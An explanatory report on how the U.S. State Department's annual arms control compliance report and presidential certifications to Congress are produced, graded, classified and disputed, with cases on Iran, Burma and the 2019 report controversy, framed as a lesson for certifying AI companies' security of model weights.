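# Annual arms control compliance reports and executive certifications to Congress

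## What the executive branch vouches for, and why Congress asks

Arms control compliance reports and executive certifications are written judgments that United States law requires the executive branch to send to Congress. Those on arms control concern whether countries are keeping their promises not to build, test, spread or hide weapons. The compliance report is a yearly State Department document that goes treaty by treaty and country by country, with a finding for each case. The April 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), has 51 public pages and may leave some findings to SECRET or TOP SECRET annexes. A certification is a signed statement that a condition set by law has been met, and aid, trade or sanctions usually depend on it. The Pressler amendment of 1985 made aid to Pakistan conditional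 on a certification that the country did not possess a nuclear device, and the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 (INARA) called for a certification on Iran every 90 days.

Congress has mostly had to take these judgments on trust because much of the evidence behind them is secret. Inspections, weapons tests and opened files have since tested some of them, so we can ask when such a judgment deserved belief. A government might want to make a similar judgment about an AI company, certifying that it can keep foreign spies from copying its model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model and lets anyone with a copy run it. Outsiders would then be in roughly the position Congress is in with a foreign weapons program, because they would have the certification but couldn't see the evidence for it. Knowing when past judgments deserved belief could help them decide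 how much to trust it.

### Why Congress asks

The executive branch, not Congress, runs the spy satellites and employs the weapons inspectors. Cold War agreements relied on "national technical means", a treaty phrase for intelligence collection, and arms treaties added routine on-site inspection only from the late 1980s, according to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a history by a then assistant secretary of state. A congressional delegation once visited Soviet sites connected with violations of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but only with Moscow's permission.

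Members of Congress learn about foreign weapons largely from the officials they are supposed to oversee. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 study *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information* attributes this to the intelligence agencies being part of the executive branch, which lets the President restrict what Congress sees. Committees receive "finished" intelligence, which analysts have already weighed and interpreted, and they get most of it in briefings. They do not routinely see the raw material, the names of sources, the methods of collection or the President's daily brief.

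A statute requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and committee members have sometimes obtained raw reports to check the judgments in a formal estimate. But no court had settled how far that duty reaches, and administrations have refused requests. When the Senate committee reviewed the prewar intelligence on Iraq, the Bush administration would not show it the presidential briefs on Iraqi weapons. Officials also have a motive to withhold intelligence. The CIA's *Sharing Secrets with Lawmakers* observes that members of Congress often use it to oppose the administration's own policies.

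A reporting law is a partial remedy. It specifies what the executive must state, which official must state it, to whom and by what date, and a recurring deadline makes it harder for the executive to stay silent when the answer is awkward. Congress uses such laws heavily. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) found more than 3,000 reporting requirements in the laws of the 2017–2019 Congress. It also found that nobody keeps a complete inventory of what is due, which makes it hard to tell whether a given report arrived on time, or at all. The compliance report dates from 1984. Early editions covered only Soviet conduct, and a 1994 statute extended the report to other countries.

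Certification requirements multiplied for more political reasons. Chinen (1999), in *Presidential Certifications in U.S. Foreign Policy Legislation*, traces their spread to the 1970s, when Congress reasserted itself after two decades of relative deference to presidents. By 1999, more than a hundred provisions of foreign policy law contained one. Lawmakers usually justify them as a way to control the executive or influence foreign governments, but Chinen thinks they are of limited use for either. In his account, they also force a public debate, help the two branches avoid a damaging confrontation, and shift the burden and risk of a decision from Congress to the President. A senator who opposes an ally's bomb program but doesn't want to be blamed for ending the alliance can vote for a condition and leave the President to certify whether it is met. Such a certification is a political act as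 well as a finding of fact, and Chinen thinks it highly unlikely that a court would review one. He considers the resulting cynicism the greatest harm of the practice.

### The report and the certificate side by side

The compliance report informs Congress, but the reporting law attaches no automatic penalty to its conclusions. The report can find a violation, record a concern where doubt about the facts or the law has prevented a determination, or state that the evidence does not support a finding. The 2025 edition, for instance, concludes that the evidence does not show that Burma violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2024, but notes continued unease about the country's silence on its past nuclear work.

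The findings still have effects. In early 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about President Trump's call to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis". According to KRDO, an American broadcaster, DiNanno suggested that alleged Chinese tests had prompted the call, and also cited the compliance report's earlier assessment that Russia had broken its own testing moratorium.

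A certification can determine whether the government may act. In January 1998 the Clinton administration certified that China had "provided clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping, and would not help, other countries to acquire nuclear explosives. The certification allowed the United States to implement a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China, which let American companies sell China civilian nuclear technology.

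| | Compliance report | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is each country keeping each agreement? | Does one stated condition hold? |
| Possible answers | Violation, concern or no finding, with reasons | A signed yes, or no certificate |
| Who answers | The Secretary of State prepares it and the President submits it | Usually the President |
| What follows | Whatever Congress and the President choose to do | Aid, trade or sanctions start, stop or continue, as the law provides |
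| Room for doubt | Several grades, pages of analysis, secret annexes | Almost none in the wording itself |

### The offices involved

The State Department drafts the compliance report. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared the early editions until 1999, when the government abolished it and moved its work into State. DiNanno (2026) told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that a July 2025 reorganization had merged the arms control bureau with the nonproliferation bureau, and that the two had often been at odds. So the bureau that led the work on the 2025 edition no longer exists under that name.

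The intelligence agencies supply the facts, and their head, the Director of National Intelligence, must formally concur before the report goes out. The Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Energy (whose department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories) and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must be consulted, but their agreement is not required. Under the reporting law, in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the report goes to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of each chamber. Certificates go to Congress or to the committees named in the relevant law.

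The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is separate from this American process. It inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections. The IAEA reports its findings, and American officials decide whether they satisfy a condition in an American statute.

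### From evidence to consequence

Compliance reports and certifications go through the same steps. Intelligence agencies assess the evidence, and officials apply a statutory standard to that assessment. An official then signs the resulting judgment, it is published, and consequences follow. Someone can distort the judgment at any of these steps, and the methods differ from one step to another.

The evidence comes from intelligence collection, inspections and other cooperative measures, open sources, diplomacy, and the accused country's own explanations. In November 2024, the head of the IAEA indicated that North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon had been idle from mid-August to mid-October, which the agency's experts considered long enough to refuel it. Choosing which sites the satellites watch, or which reports reach senior officials, can distort a judgment at this stage even if no evidence is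 forged.

The U.S. State Department went beyond the observation that a reactor was idle and assessed the activity as consistent with continued production of fissile material, the plutonium or uranium used in a bomb. Analysts come under pressure at this stage, and War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* relays four forms of this pressure from the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal. Analysts may deliberately change an assessment to support a policy. Policymakers may use procedural rules to influence the assessment, or choose whichever competing assessment suits them. It is harder to detect when analysts soften a paper without being asked because earlier unwelcome papers drew angry reactions.

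Then someone has to match the assessment to the statutory standard, the exact wording of the law. The 1998 China certificate shows why that wording matters. The administration certified that China had given assurances, which is a statement about what Beijing had told Washington. That same month, according to press accounts that Chinen cites, American officials discovered and stopped secret talks between China and Iran about chemicals that could be used to enrich uranium. Critics called the certificate unjustified, but read literally it could still be true, since China had given the assurances. An official can reach a different answer from the same facts by reading the standard more narrowly, and Congress can choose wording that allows this.

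A political official signs the certification, knowing the consequences of granting or refusing it. In 1998, the Clinton administration certified that Mexico had "cooperated fully" against the drug trade, which spared the country economic sanctions. But the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, the agency closest to the facts, told a House subcommittee that he did not believe Mexico had met its goals or succeeded in cooperating.

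The executive branch also decides, less visibly, what goes into the public text, what goes into the classified annex, and when to release either. In April 2020 the State Department released an executive summary of that year's compliance report, with the full text and annexes to follow after a declassification review, as Ford notes. Delays are common, so a late report is weak evidence of motive. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, examined a different duty, the reporting of international agreements, and found that State reported nearly a third of them late between October 2023 and March 2025. Agencies must now also send most mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office for public posting, between 30 and 60 days after Congress receives them, though GPO's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* allows for exceptions.

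The last step is the consequence, which the executive may be able to avoid with a waiver, a legal power to continue even though the condition is not met. The consequence can influence earlier steps, because officials may assess the evidence knowing that an ally will lose aid if they do not certify. This pressure probably most affects how they interpret the standard and whether they sign. The compliance report carries no automatic penalty, so pressure is more likely to affect its wording and timing.

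### Pressure toward alarm and toward reassurance

Politicization means letting a desired policy change the wording, selection, timing or classification of a judgment that should rest on evidence. In 1992 Congress amended the National Security Act to require that intelligence analysis be "timely, objective, [and] independent of political considerations", according to an article published by the CIA. The desired policy need not be the President's. Zulauf, writing in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* as the official who hears complaints about slanted analysis, mentions both disputes over policy preferences inside the agencies and influence from outside them.

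Officials can politicize intelligence by inflating a threat to justify a war, a sanction or an exit from a treaty. Arms control gives them at least as much reason to play down a threat. An administration that wants to keep aid flowing to an ally, or to protect an agreement it negotiated, has reason to find the evidence of cheating inconclusive. Critics have made both complaints about the compliance report. In *Annual Compliance Report*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation under President Obama, Spring and Dodge (2012) called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and wanted Congress to demand more. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* faulted the 2020 edition, under President Trump, for accusing others on little evidence while the administration was itself leaving arms agreements. Neither complaint proves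 that the report was politicized, because ambiguity can be an honest account of thin evidence, and proof missing from the public text may be in an annex.

Accusing others of politicizing intelligence can also serve political ends. Under its director John Ratcliffe, the CIA reopened an old assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump, and denounced it as corrupt and politicized. Months later it retracted 19 finished intelligence products, saying they failed to meet objectivity standards. An article in Lawfare says the director made that charge without evidence, and each side in the dispute accuses the other of politicizing intelligence.

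Some disappointing judgments are not politicized. Analysts make honest mistakes in both directions. A President who acknowledges that a condition has failed and uses a lawful waiver to continue the aid also leaves the finding intact, however unwise the policy. Politicization begins when officials change the finding to avoid that admission. Because motives are rarely documented, it is more useful to compare the signed judgment with what analysts had written at the time and with what inspectors or the country's later conduct revealed.

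## How the compliance report is written and what its grades mean

In the first compliance report, in 1984, the Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive biological weapons program, which the Biological Weapons Convention forbids, and had violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also faulted the Soviet Union for giving no notice of a 1981 military exercise. In 1985 the administration counted nine cases of Soviet violations, according to Ford.

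American officials used these findings as leverage, telling Moscow that new agreements on strategic and space weapons would be impossible until it corrected a radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, eventually conceded that the radar was "a clear violation", and by the 1991 edition the Soviets had begun dismantling it. Ford credits American pressure, but the Cold War was also ending, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed.

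### How Congress built the present law

Section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code governs the report. PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress*, a web page, reproduces the section and lists its amendments, which show what Congress thought was missing at each stage.

In 1994 Congress required the report to also discuss foreign governments that break binding commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons. If the President reports in two consecutive editions that a country is not fully keeping such commitments, the second edition must assess what would compensate for the violations.

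Until April 1999, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared the report in consultation with the Secretary of State and the head of intelligence. The 1998 amendment, which took effect that month, gave the drafting to the State Department and required the intelligence chief to concur. It also required the report to summarize in detail, at least in classified annexes, what the intelligence agencies had concluded about possible breaches. The State Department could still disagree with the agencies, but it could no longer lawfully withhold their conclusions from the committees.

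Another amendment, in 1999, extended the report to cover political commitments as well as agreements, and named the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to restrain missile exports. In 2002, Congress moved the deadline from January 31 to April 15. In 2013, it expanded the list of recipients from the Speaker of the House and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to six committees, including the two intelligence committees.

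### What the report must contain

Under the present text, the President's report has six required parts:

1. the administration's arms control objectives for the coming year;
2. the state of any negotiations and their prospects;
3. an assessment of how well the United States keeps its own obligations, with any substantive questions raised about its conduct and any corrective action;
4. an assessment of other countries, which for each disputed agreement must describe the issue, the damage to American security and the steps that might repair it;
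5. a discussion of serious breaches of nuclear nonproliferation commitments, including their combined military significance;
6. a list of "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable.

The public text of the April 2025 edition follows this list only in part. It has no chapter on objectives or negotiations. The Iran and Burma entries each have a finding, a description of the conduct, an analysis, and an account of efforts to resolve the problem, but no separate assessment of damage to the United States. State may cover these matters in the annexes or in other documents. For example, it assessed Russia's conduct under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in a separate report that it appended.

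The sixth part, which Congress added in 1999, makes it harder to hide a dispute altogether. Officials may keep the evidence secret, but where "practicable" they are supposed to acknowledge publicly that a question exists. The executive decides what is practicable and may put some concerns only in the annexes.

Under the same amendment, once a significant compliance question has appeared in any edition since 1995, every later edition must discuss it until the question is resolved and the President has reported the resolution in detail to Congress. The 2025 edition therefore still has an entry on Syria's undeclared reactor at al-Kibar, which was destroyed in 2007. State had nothing new to report for 2024 and kept its finding that Syria is violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even though Bashar al-Assad lost power that December.

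### The June 15 fallback

Administrations repeatedly missed the April 15 deadline. The 2010 and 2014 editions came out in July, and the 2012 edition in August. In 2013 Congress added a requirement to brief the committees by May 15 each year, and in 2015 it replaced the briefing with a stronger requirement. If the President has not submitted the report by April 15, the Director of National Intelligence must now send Congress an assessment of other countries' compliance by June 15.

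The Director's assessment would be narrower than the President's. It need not cover American conduct, assess damage or recommend a response, and the law does not require the Director to consult State. It must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary. If the President delays, the intelligence agencies may describe the violations first, without State's wording. That gives State a reason to finish on time. But the Director also works for the President, and the section sets no penalty for missing the second deadline.

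In 2017, Congress also required the Director to notify committees within 15 days of judging that a Russian weapon was inconsistent with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles.

The fallback has a gap because the section does not define what counts as submitting the report. An administration could argue that the executive summary the State Department sent on April 15, 2020, ahead of the full text, met the deadline, and a committee could disagree.

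### Violations, concerns and non-adherence

To grade a country, the State Department begins with the exact words of the obligation and interprets them under international law. It then compares them with what the U.S. government knows about the country's conduct. A grade can therefore change if either the facts or the legal interpretation changes.

The April 2025 edition defines a violation, or "non-compliance", as an act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a country's obligations under an international agreement. For a compliance concern, State needs only reason to believe that the country may have broken an obligation during the year. State uses a parallel pair of terms for political commitments, which are not legally binding.

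| What the United States has concluded | Legally binding agreement | Political commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The country broke it | Violation, or non-compliance | Non-adherence |
| The country may have broken it, but doubt remains | Compliance concern | Adherence concern |
| The country might break it in future | No finding | No finding |

North Korea's entry contains both kinds of judgment. The State Department found the country in violation of its IAEA safeguards obligations, which are binding. It also found that North Korea was not adhering to the joint statement from the 2018 Singapore summit with President Trump, which is a political commitment.

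Political commitments are often loosely worded, so these grades can depend heavily on whose interpretation State uses. For example, several countries have declared a moratorium on nuclear tests without saying exactly what it forbids. In 2020 State judged some Russian activities against the American "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction. It found that Russia had failed to adhere, but said it did not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. Russia denied departing from its obligations.

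State does not explain why possible future breaches get no finding, but the reason seems to follow from its definition of a violation as something a country has done or failed to do. A country that has only taken steps the treaty allows toward a forbidden act hasn't yet committed a violation. State also notes that violations may give rise to legal remedies, and it would be hard to claim a remedy for a breach that hasn't happened.

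Officials can still express worry about future compliance. When Russia announced in 2016 that it was suspending an agreement to dispose of surplus plutonium, the State Department concluded that the announcement was not itself a violation but raised concerns about Russia's "future adherence". The drawback of the rule is that the report may not grade the development a policymaker most wants to hear about, and Iran is the clearest example.

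### Iran: no weapon, but a violation

In 2024, the State Department judged Iran against two articles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article II forbids Iran to make or acquire a nuclear weapon, or to seek or receive help in making one. Article III requires it to accept IAEA safeguards, which involve declaring and accounting for nuclear material and admitting inspectors.

On the first article, the U.S. State Department assessed that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, but it found that Iran had violated the second.

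Part of the evidence for the violation came from Turquzabad and Varamin, two sites Iran had never declared to the IAEA. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad, and the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work at both sites in about 2003. It wanted a technically credible explanation for the uranium traces at both, and wanted to know where the material or contaminated equipment had gone. Iran replied that it had declared everything and that no nuclear activity or storage had ever taken place at Turquzabad.

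Iran carried out undeclared experiments with uranium metal at a laboratory in Tehran between 1995 and 2000, and the amount of uranium it later declared did not match what inspectors measured. Iran submitted revised accounts in February 2024, but the IAEA answered in May that measurement error could not explain a discrepancy of about 30 kilograms of natural uranium.

The last ground was that Iran had provided no designs for new reactors. Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires it to hand over preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and Iranian officials had said publicly in 2023 that they had chosen sites for the reactors. Iran claimed to have suspended the rule, but the IAEA maintained that Iran could not do so unilaterally.

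Iran had a duty to answer the inspectors, and State judged that it had not done so. That judgment did not require proof that Iran was building a bomb. A satisfactory answer can narrow a case. In 2023 Iran offered a possible explanation for uranium particles at a third site, Marivan, and the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding, though it still held that undeclared nuclear-related work had taken place there.

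State then described facts it considered worrying but did not grade as breaches. By late October 2024, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 5,807 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 182 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction.) State saw no credible peaceful purpose for the highly enriched part, and noted that this stockpile and Iran's advanced centrifuges would shorten the time needed to produce material for a weapon. But the treaty does not prohibit enrichment itself. Iran also did not break its safeguards agreement by barring several experienced inspectors, although the head of the IAEA warned that this harmed the agency's ability to inspect.

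The long form of the Iran entry lets State report that Iran was violating the treaty but had not made a weapon, and describe the unexplained particles, the missing designs and the 60 percent uranium, without exaggerating any of it. If the law had asked only whether Iran was keeping the treaty, the answer would have been no, and many people would have concluded that Iran had built a bomb. A report only on whether Iran had made a weapon would have been accurate and reassuring, but Congress would have learned nothing from it about the particles, the designs or the uranium. The long form is harder to use, though, because a member of Congress who wants to know how worried to be has to weigh a reassuring finding, a violation and an ungraded stockpile against one another.

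### Burma: no violation, and still a concern

In an entry of less than a page, the State Department found no proven violation by Burma but expressed concern about past nuclear work. It wrote under two headings that it had nothing new to report, and it referred readers to the 2011 and 2012 editions for details of its concern.

This entry does not quite fit the published definition of a compliance concern, which requires reason to believe that a country may have broken its obligations during the reporting year. State makes no such claim about 2024. The entry is probably still there because State must keep open questions in the report, and nobody has answered this old one.

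To try to settle the matter, State wants Burma to bring into force an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to more information and places. It also wants Burma to accept, where applicable, the updated version of a protocol that reduces inspections for countries with very little nuclear material. Contact with Burma's government fell sharply after the 2021 military coup, so State has been planning how to work on the question with a future civilian government.

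A certificate could not easily express this uncertainty. Certifying that Burma complies would have closed a question that State considers open, and refusing to certify it would have implied an accusation that the evidence does not support. The duty to repeat the concern keeps it visible but doesn't produce new evidence, and an entry that refers readers to documents more than a decade old gives them little help in judging how serious the concern is today.

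### The United States grades itself

The law requires the administration to assess American conduct too, and in the 2025 edition it found the United States in compliance with all of its obligations. State wrote that when another country formally raises a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm" that its actions complied. That wording suggests the review starts from the assumption that they did. The statute also calls for a compilation of the substantive questions raised during the year, but the public chapter on American conduct doesn't list any.

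A grade can depend heavily on a legal argument, as it did with New START. In 2023 the United States stopped giving Russia the treaty's twice-yearly data updates, various notifications and missile test data, and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. State still graded American conduct as consistent with the treaty because it considered these steps lawful countermeasures to Russian violations. It argued that the steps were proportionate and reversible, and that Washington had given notice of them and still observed the treaty's limits on weapons. These are real legal conditions and State may well be right, but in this chapter it is judging its own argument.

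A country that lawfully leaves an agreement does not violate it, so it can have a perfect compliance record while abandoning arms control. The Federation of American Scientists criticized American withdrawals in 2020. By then the Trump administration had announced that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly over one another's territory, and had hinted at a return to nuclear testing. Ford, who was in the administration at the time, blamed Moscow. He said the United States left the INF Treaty only after years of Russian cheating, and that Russia had repeatedly violated Open Skies as well. That may justify the withdrawals, but it doesn't make the United States' assessment of its own compliance any more independent.

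The State Department's best evidence of American compliance comes from international inspectors, who verified that the United States had destroyed its declared chemical weapons, a task it finished in July 2023. American chemical plants above certain thresholds must also accept on-site inspection. For other obligations, the public mostly has to rely on the government's own word. The compliance review groups that oversee the military's conduct are themselves part of the Defense Department. Congress can hold hearings, but it depends on the executive branch for much of the information it would need to know what to ask.

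### Is the wording too vague to act on?

Spring and Dodge made this complaint in 2012. They found very few conclusive assessments in that year's edition and wanted a return to the standard of the 2005 edition, which was about three times as long. On Russia's biological research, for example, State had written that it was unclear whether Russia had met its obligations. They also wanted a clear account of how the United States should respond.

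State's wording on Russia softened between 2005 and 2010. In 2005 State judged that Russia still had an offensive biological weapons program. By 2010 it was reporting Russian research that might have either peaceful or military uses, with no indication that the purpose was forbidden. It also said it was unclear whether Russia had dealt properly with what it inherited from the Soviet program. On chemical weapons, State found in 2005 that Russia's declarations were incomplete, but in 2010 it said it was "unable to ascertain" whether they were complete.

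Softer language predates President Obama, although Spring and Dodge attributed the 2012 edition to his administration's policy preferences. In 2003, under President George W. Bush, the State Department found that Russian entities had made missile-related transfers contrary to the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. In 2005, still under Bush, it wrote that problematic transfers continued but that Russia's commitments did not directly preclude them. The evidence, the legal reading, or the diplomatic mood may have changed, but we can't tell which from the published text.

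Spring and Dodge also offered a more innocent explanation, that the United States might lack the satellites, sensors and other intelligence resources needed to reach firm conclusions. If so, firmer wording would have hidden that shortage. The U.S. State Department's 2025 definitions avoid this by reserving "violation" for cases in which the government has reached a determination. Congress can then take a "concern" to mean that officials see a problem but have not been able to prove it.

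That answers the complaint about uncertain findings better than the complaint about what to do next. The statute calls for a damage assessment and recommendations whenever compliance questions exist, and officials can supply both even when they admit they are unsure of the facts. They could also explain why they are unsure, since phrases such as "it remains unclear" don't always distinguish a gap in the evidence, which might require better intelligence, from a dispute over a treaty's meaning, which might require negotiation.

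### The missing 2026 edition

Searches of the web and news coverage found no 2026 compliance report as of early December 2026. In February, The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* called the April 2025 edition the most recent, but the next one was not yet due. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on November 19, lists the year's arms control hearings and several official statements but no new compliance report. That omission is only weak evidence that none was issued, since the compliance report is not the paper's subject.

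The administration may have sent Congress a report without releasing it publicly, or may have released one that drew little attention. If Congress received the report by April 15, the rules on mandated reports would have required a public copy online by mid-June, unless an exception applied.

No June report from the Director of National Intelligence has surfaced either, so it is unknown whether the fallback was used. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) has a short section on arms control, but it can't count as the substitute because the Director published it in March, under a different law and before the compliance report was due.

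The office responsible for the report also changed. The U.S. State Department (2024) had named the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability as the lead on compliance work, but the July 2025 reorganization made it part of the new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Christopher Yeaw, the President's choice to run the merged bureau, was still a nominee in November 2025 (Yeaw, *Opening Statement of Dr. Christopher Yeaw*, 2025) and was in office by March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee scheduled a public hearing with him for June 30, 2026, then postponed it until further notice (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Arms Control and Nonproliferation in an Era of Great Power Competition*, 2026).

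The reorganization does not excuse a missing report, because the law assigns the report to the Secretary of State rather than to a particular bureau. But it could affect the report's content. DiNanno told senators that the new bureau had brought one civil nuclear cooperation agreement into force and finished negotiating with five more partners, and he described the deals as lucrative for American industry. If the bureau has also inherited the compliance report, the same officials may have to negotiate nuclear trade with a country and grade its nonproliferation record. DiNanno presented the end of friction between the two old bureaus as a gain in efficiency, but some of that friction may have been useful if it meant that people with no stake in an agreement were checking whether the other side kept it.

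## What the public version leaves to the classified annex

The State Department writes an unclassified version of the compliance report for the public, along with a SECRET annex and a TOP SECRET/SCI annex that cleared members and staff of Congress can read. SCI stands for sensitive compartmented information, which even someone with a top secret clearance may see only with separate permission for the source or program involved.

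Each paragraph of a classified document has a mark, such as "(S)" for secret or "(U)" for unclassified, that shows whether it needs protection. A classified annex can therefore contain unclassified paragraphs.

Under the U.S. Code, the report itself must be unclassified, with annexes "as appropriate". The report, or at least an annex, must summarize the intelligence agencies' information and analysis as well as their conclusions, so State can't give the committees only a conclusion. This requirement excludes American conduct but covers possible breaches as well as proven ones, so it applies even when State made no finding.

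### What a pointer to the annex reveals

Some public entries end with a note that a "higher classification version" contains more. In the August 2019 edition, the U.S. State Department added this note to entries with very different amounts of public evidence. The entry on Russia's breach of the INF Treaty named the missile and its design bureau and explained how Russia had used a fixed launcher to disguise long-range tests. *New Language in the 2019 report* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2019) reproduces that entry at length. The entry on Chinese nuclear testing described China's conduct in one sentence before referring readers to the classified version.

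A reader can infer from the reference to the classified annex that officials have more material and consider it too sensitive to publish, but not that it strengthens the case. The material could be an intercepted conversation that confirms the finding, or a warning that an agency has little confidence in it.

An entry with no reference to the classified annex may also have secret material behind it. The Iran entry in the same edition has no such reference, but when a reporter asked about Iran's hidden nuclear records, the State Department's spokeswoman said she wanted to be careful because there was a classified annex, according to the *Department Press Briefing* (2019).

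A country's absence from the public text doesn't prove that it complied. The State Department wrote in 2019 that it made some findings of violation only in the TOP SECRET/SCI version, and State Department (2023) repeated that some findings and concerns appeared only in the annexes. Outsiders can't tell how many such findings there are, so they depend on members of Congress to compare the texts and to complain if the public one misrepresents the whole, as three committee chairmen did in 2019.

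### The 12 pages of April 2019

On April 15, 2019, the day the report was due, the State Department sent Congress a 12-page unclassified version, down from 45 pages in 2018. The department posted the new version on its website the next day, removed it, and restored it a day later without explanation (Landay and Mohammed, *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report*, Reuters, 2019).

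The new text mostly described "trends" instead of giving the usual findings and analysis. Its coverage of the Non-Proliferation Treaty replaced the country assessments with a few paragraphs headed "Country Concerns" and left out Burma. The law requires every edition to discuss an open question until it is resolved, so State must have either covered Burma in the annex or broken the law. The text also did not discuss whether Russia was complying with New START and the INF Treaty, although the United States had announced in February that it was leaving the INF Treaty because of Russian cheating.

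Iran got the most attention in the nuclear section. The U.S. State Department wrote that Iran had kept the archive of its past weapons program, which Israel seized and disclosed in 2018, and had kept many of the program's scientists working together under their old leader. The department said this raised serious questions about whether Iran wanted to preserve the option of resuming the work. It added that any undeclared nuclear material that Iran could not explain "could constitute a violation" of the treaty, but it offered no evidence that Iran had undeclared material.

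The State Department left out the American intelligence judgment that Iran had stopped its weapons program in 2003. It also left out the IAEA's finding that Iran was keeping to the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal (the JCPOA), which the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Says Iran Abiding by Nuclear Deal* covered that spring. The 2018 edition had affirmed that Iran was meeting its commitments, according to Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books* (2019), a critique by a former official of the bureau that drafted the report.

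Five anonymous sources told Landay and Mohammed about a dispute between the report's drafters and officials at the intelligence agencies and in the State Department itself. The dissenters thought the text was slanted against Iran, and it reminded several sources of the intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. Three sources said the report reflected a disagreement between Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose bureau drafted it, and her superior, Under Secretary Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces in a report that is traditionally based on legal analysis of intelligence.

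One former official gave a less sinister account, saying the first draft was inadequate because it had obvious errors and the version meant for the public contained classified information. Bias and incompetence may both have played a part, and the sources don't show which mattered more.

The State Department's spokeswoman told Reuters that the judgment on Iran was "informed by careful assessment of all relevant information". She said the department had published the text to meet the April 15 deadline, and that a longer unclassified version would follow once officials had reviewed what they could release from the classified report. On the missing INF finding, she said the American position was clear. She did not address the internal dispute.

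### The chairmen's letter

On May 16 the Democratic chairmen of the House intelligence, foreign affairs and armed services committees, Adam Schiff, Eliot Engel and Adam Smith, wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo. The letter appears in the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents on Arms Control* (2019). Their most specific accusation, made in a footnote, is that the classified annex contained dozens of paragraphs already marked "(U)", many of which resembled passages State had published in earlier years.

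The chairmen concluded that the State Department had broken the reporting law. They also suspected that it had violated Executive Order 13526, which bars officials from classifying information that needs no protection in order to delay its release. They saw no legal basis for submitting several unclassified versions of different lengths. They asked for a briefing and documents by May 23, including an account of what political appointees had done to the final text.

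The footnote weakens State's defense, because nobody needs to declassify a paragraph marked "(U)". State may still have wanted to check such paragraphs before publication. Ford wrote of a "declassification and release review" when describing the 2020 edition, which suggests that release is a separate decision from declassification. But that is a weak reason for withholding material if State had published similar passages the year before. The chairmen could also use the marks to make their accusation in public without revealing a secret, although the public can't check it without seeing the annex.

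The State Department missed the deadline, a congressional aide said in Reuters' *U.S. State Department Misses Deadline To Explain Iran Arms Control Report* (2019). An American official said the chairmen would soon be invited to a briefing, but the aide said no invitation had arrived. Poblete left her post in June. The department gave no reason, according to The Week's *Top U.S. arms control official reportedly quits State Department*, which cited a Washington Post report that she and Thompson had clashed repeatedly.

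### What the August version restored

The longer unclassified version came out in August and ran to at least 65 pages. In *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence*, Rosen (2019) reported for the Sinclair Broadcast Group that the controversy had led State to reassign the report from Poblete's old bureau to the nonproliferation bureau.

The August text again included country findings on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including one on Burma. It also had ten pages on the INF Treaty and an entry on New START. It assessed four foreign countries' compliance with the ban on biological weapons, whereas the 2018 edition had covered only Russia. CSIS, a Washington think tank, described the text as completely revised and much closer in tone and content to earlier years' reports.

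In the Iran entry, State now reported the intelligence agencies' assessment that Iran was not doing the key work needed to produce a nuclear device. It kept the passages on the archive and the scientists but did not restore a judgment on whether Iran was complying with the nuclear deal. The United States had left the deal in May 2018, and State wrote that it would therefore describe Iran's conduct "without making adherence assessments".

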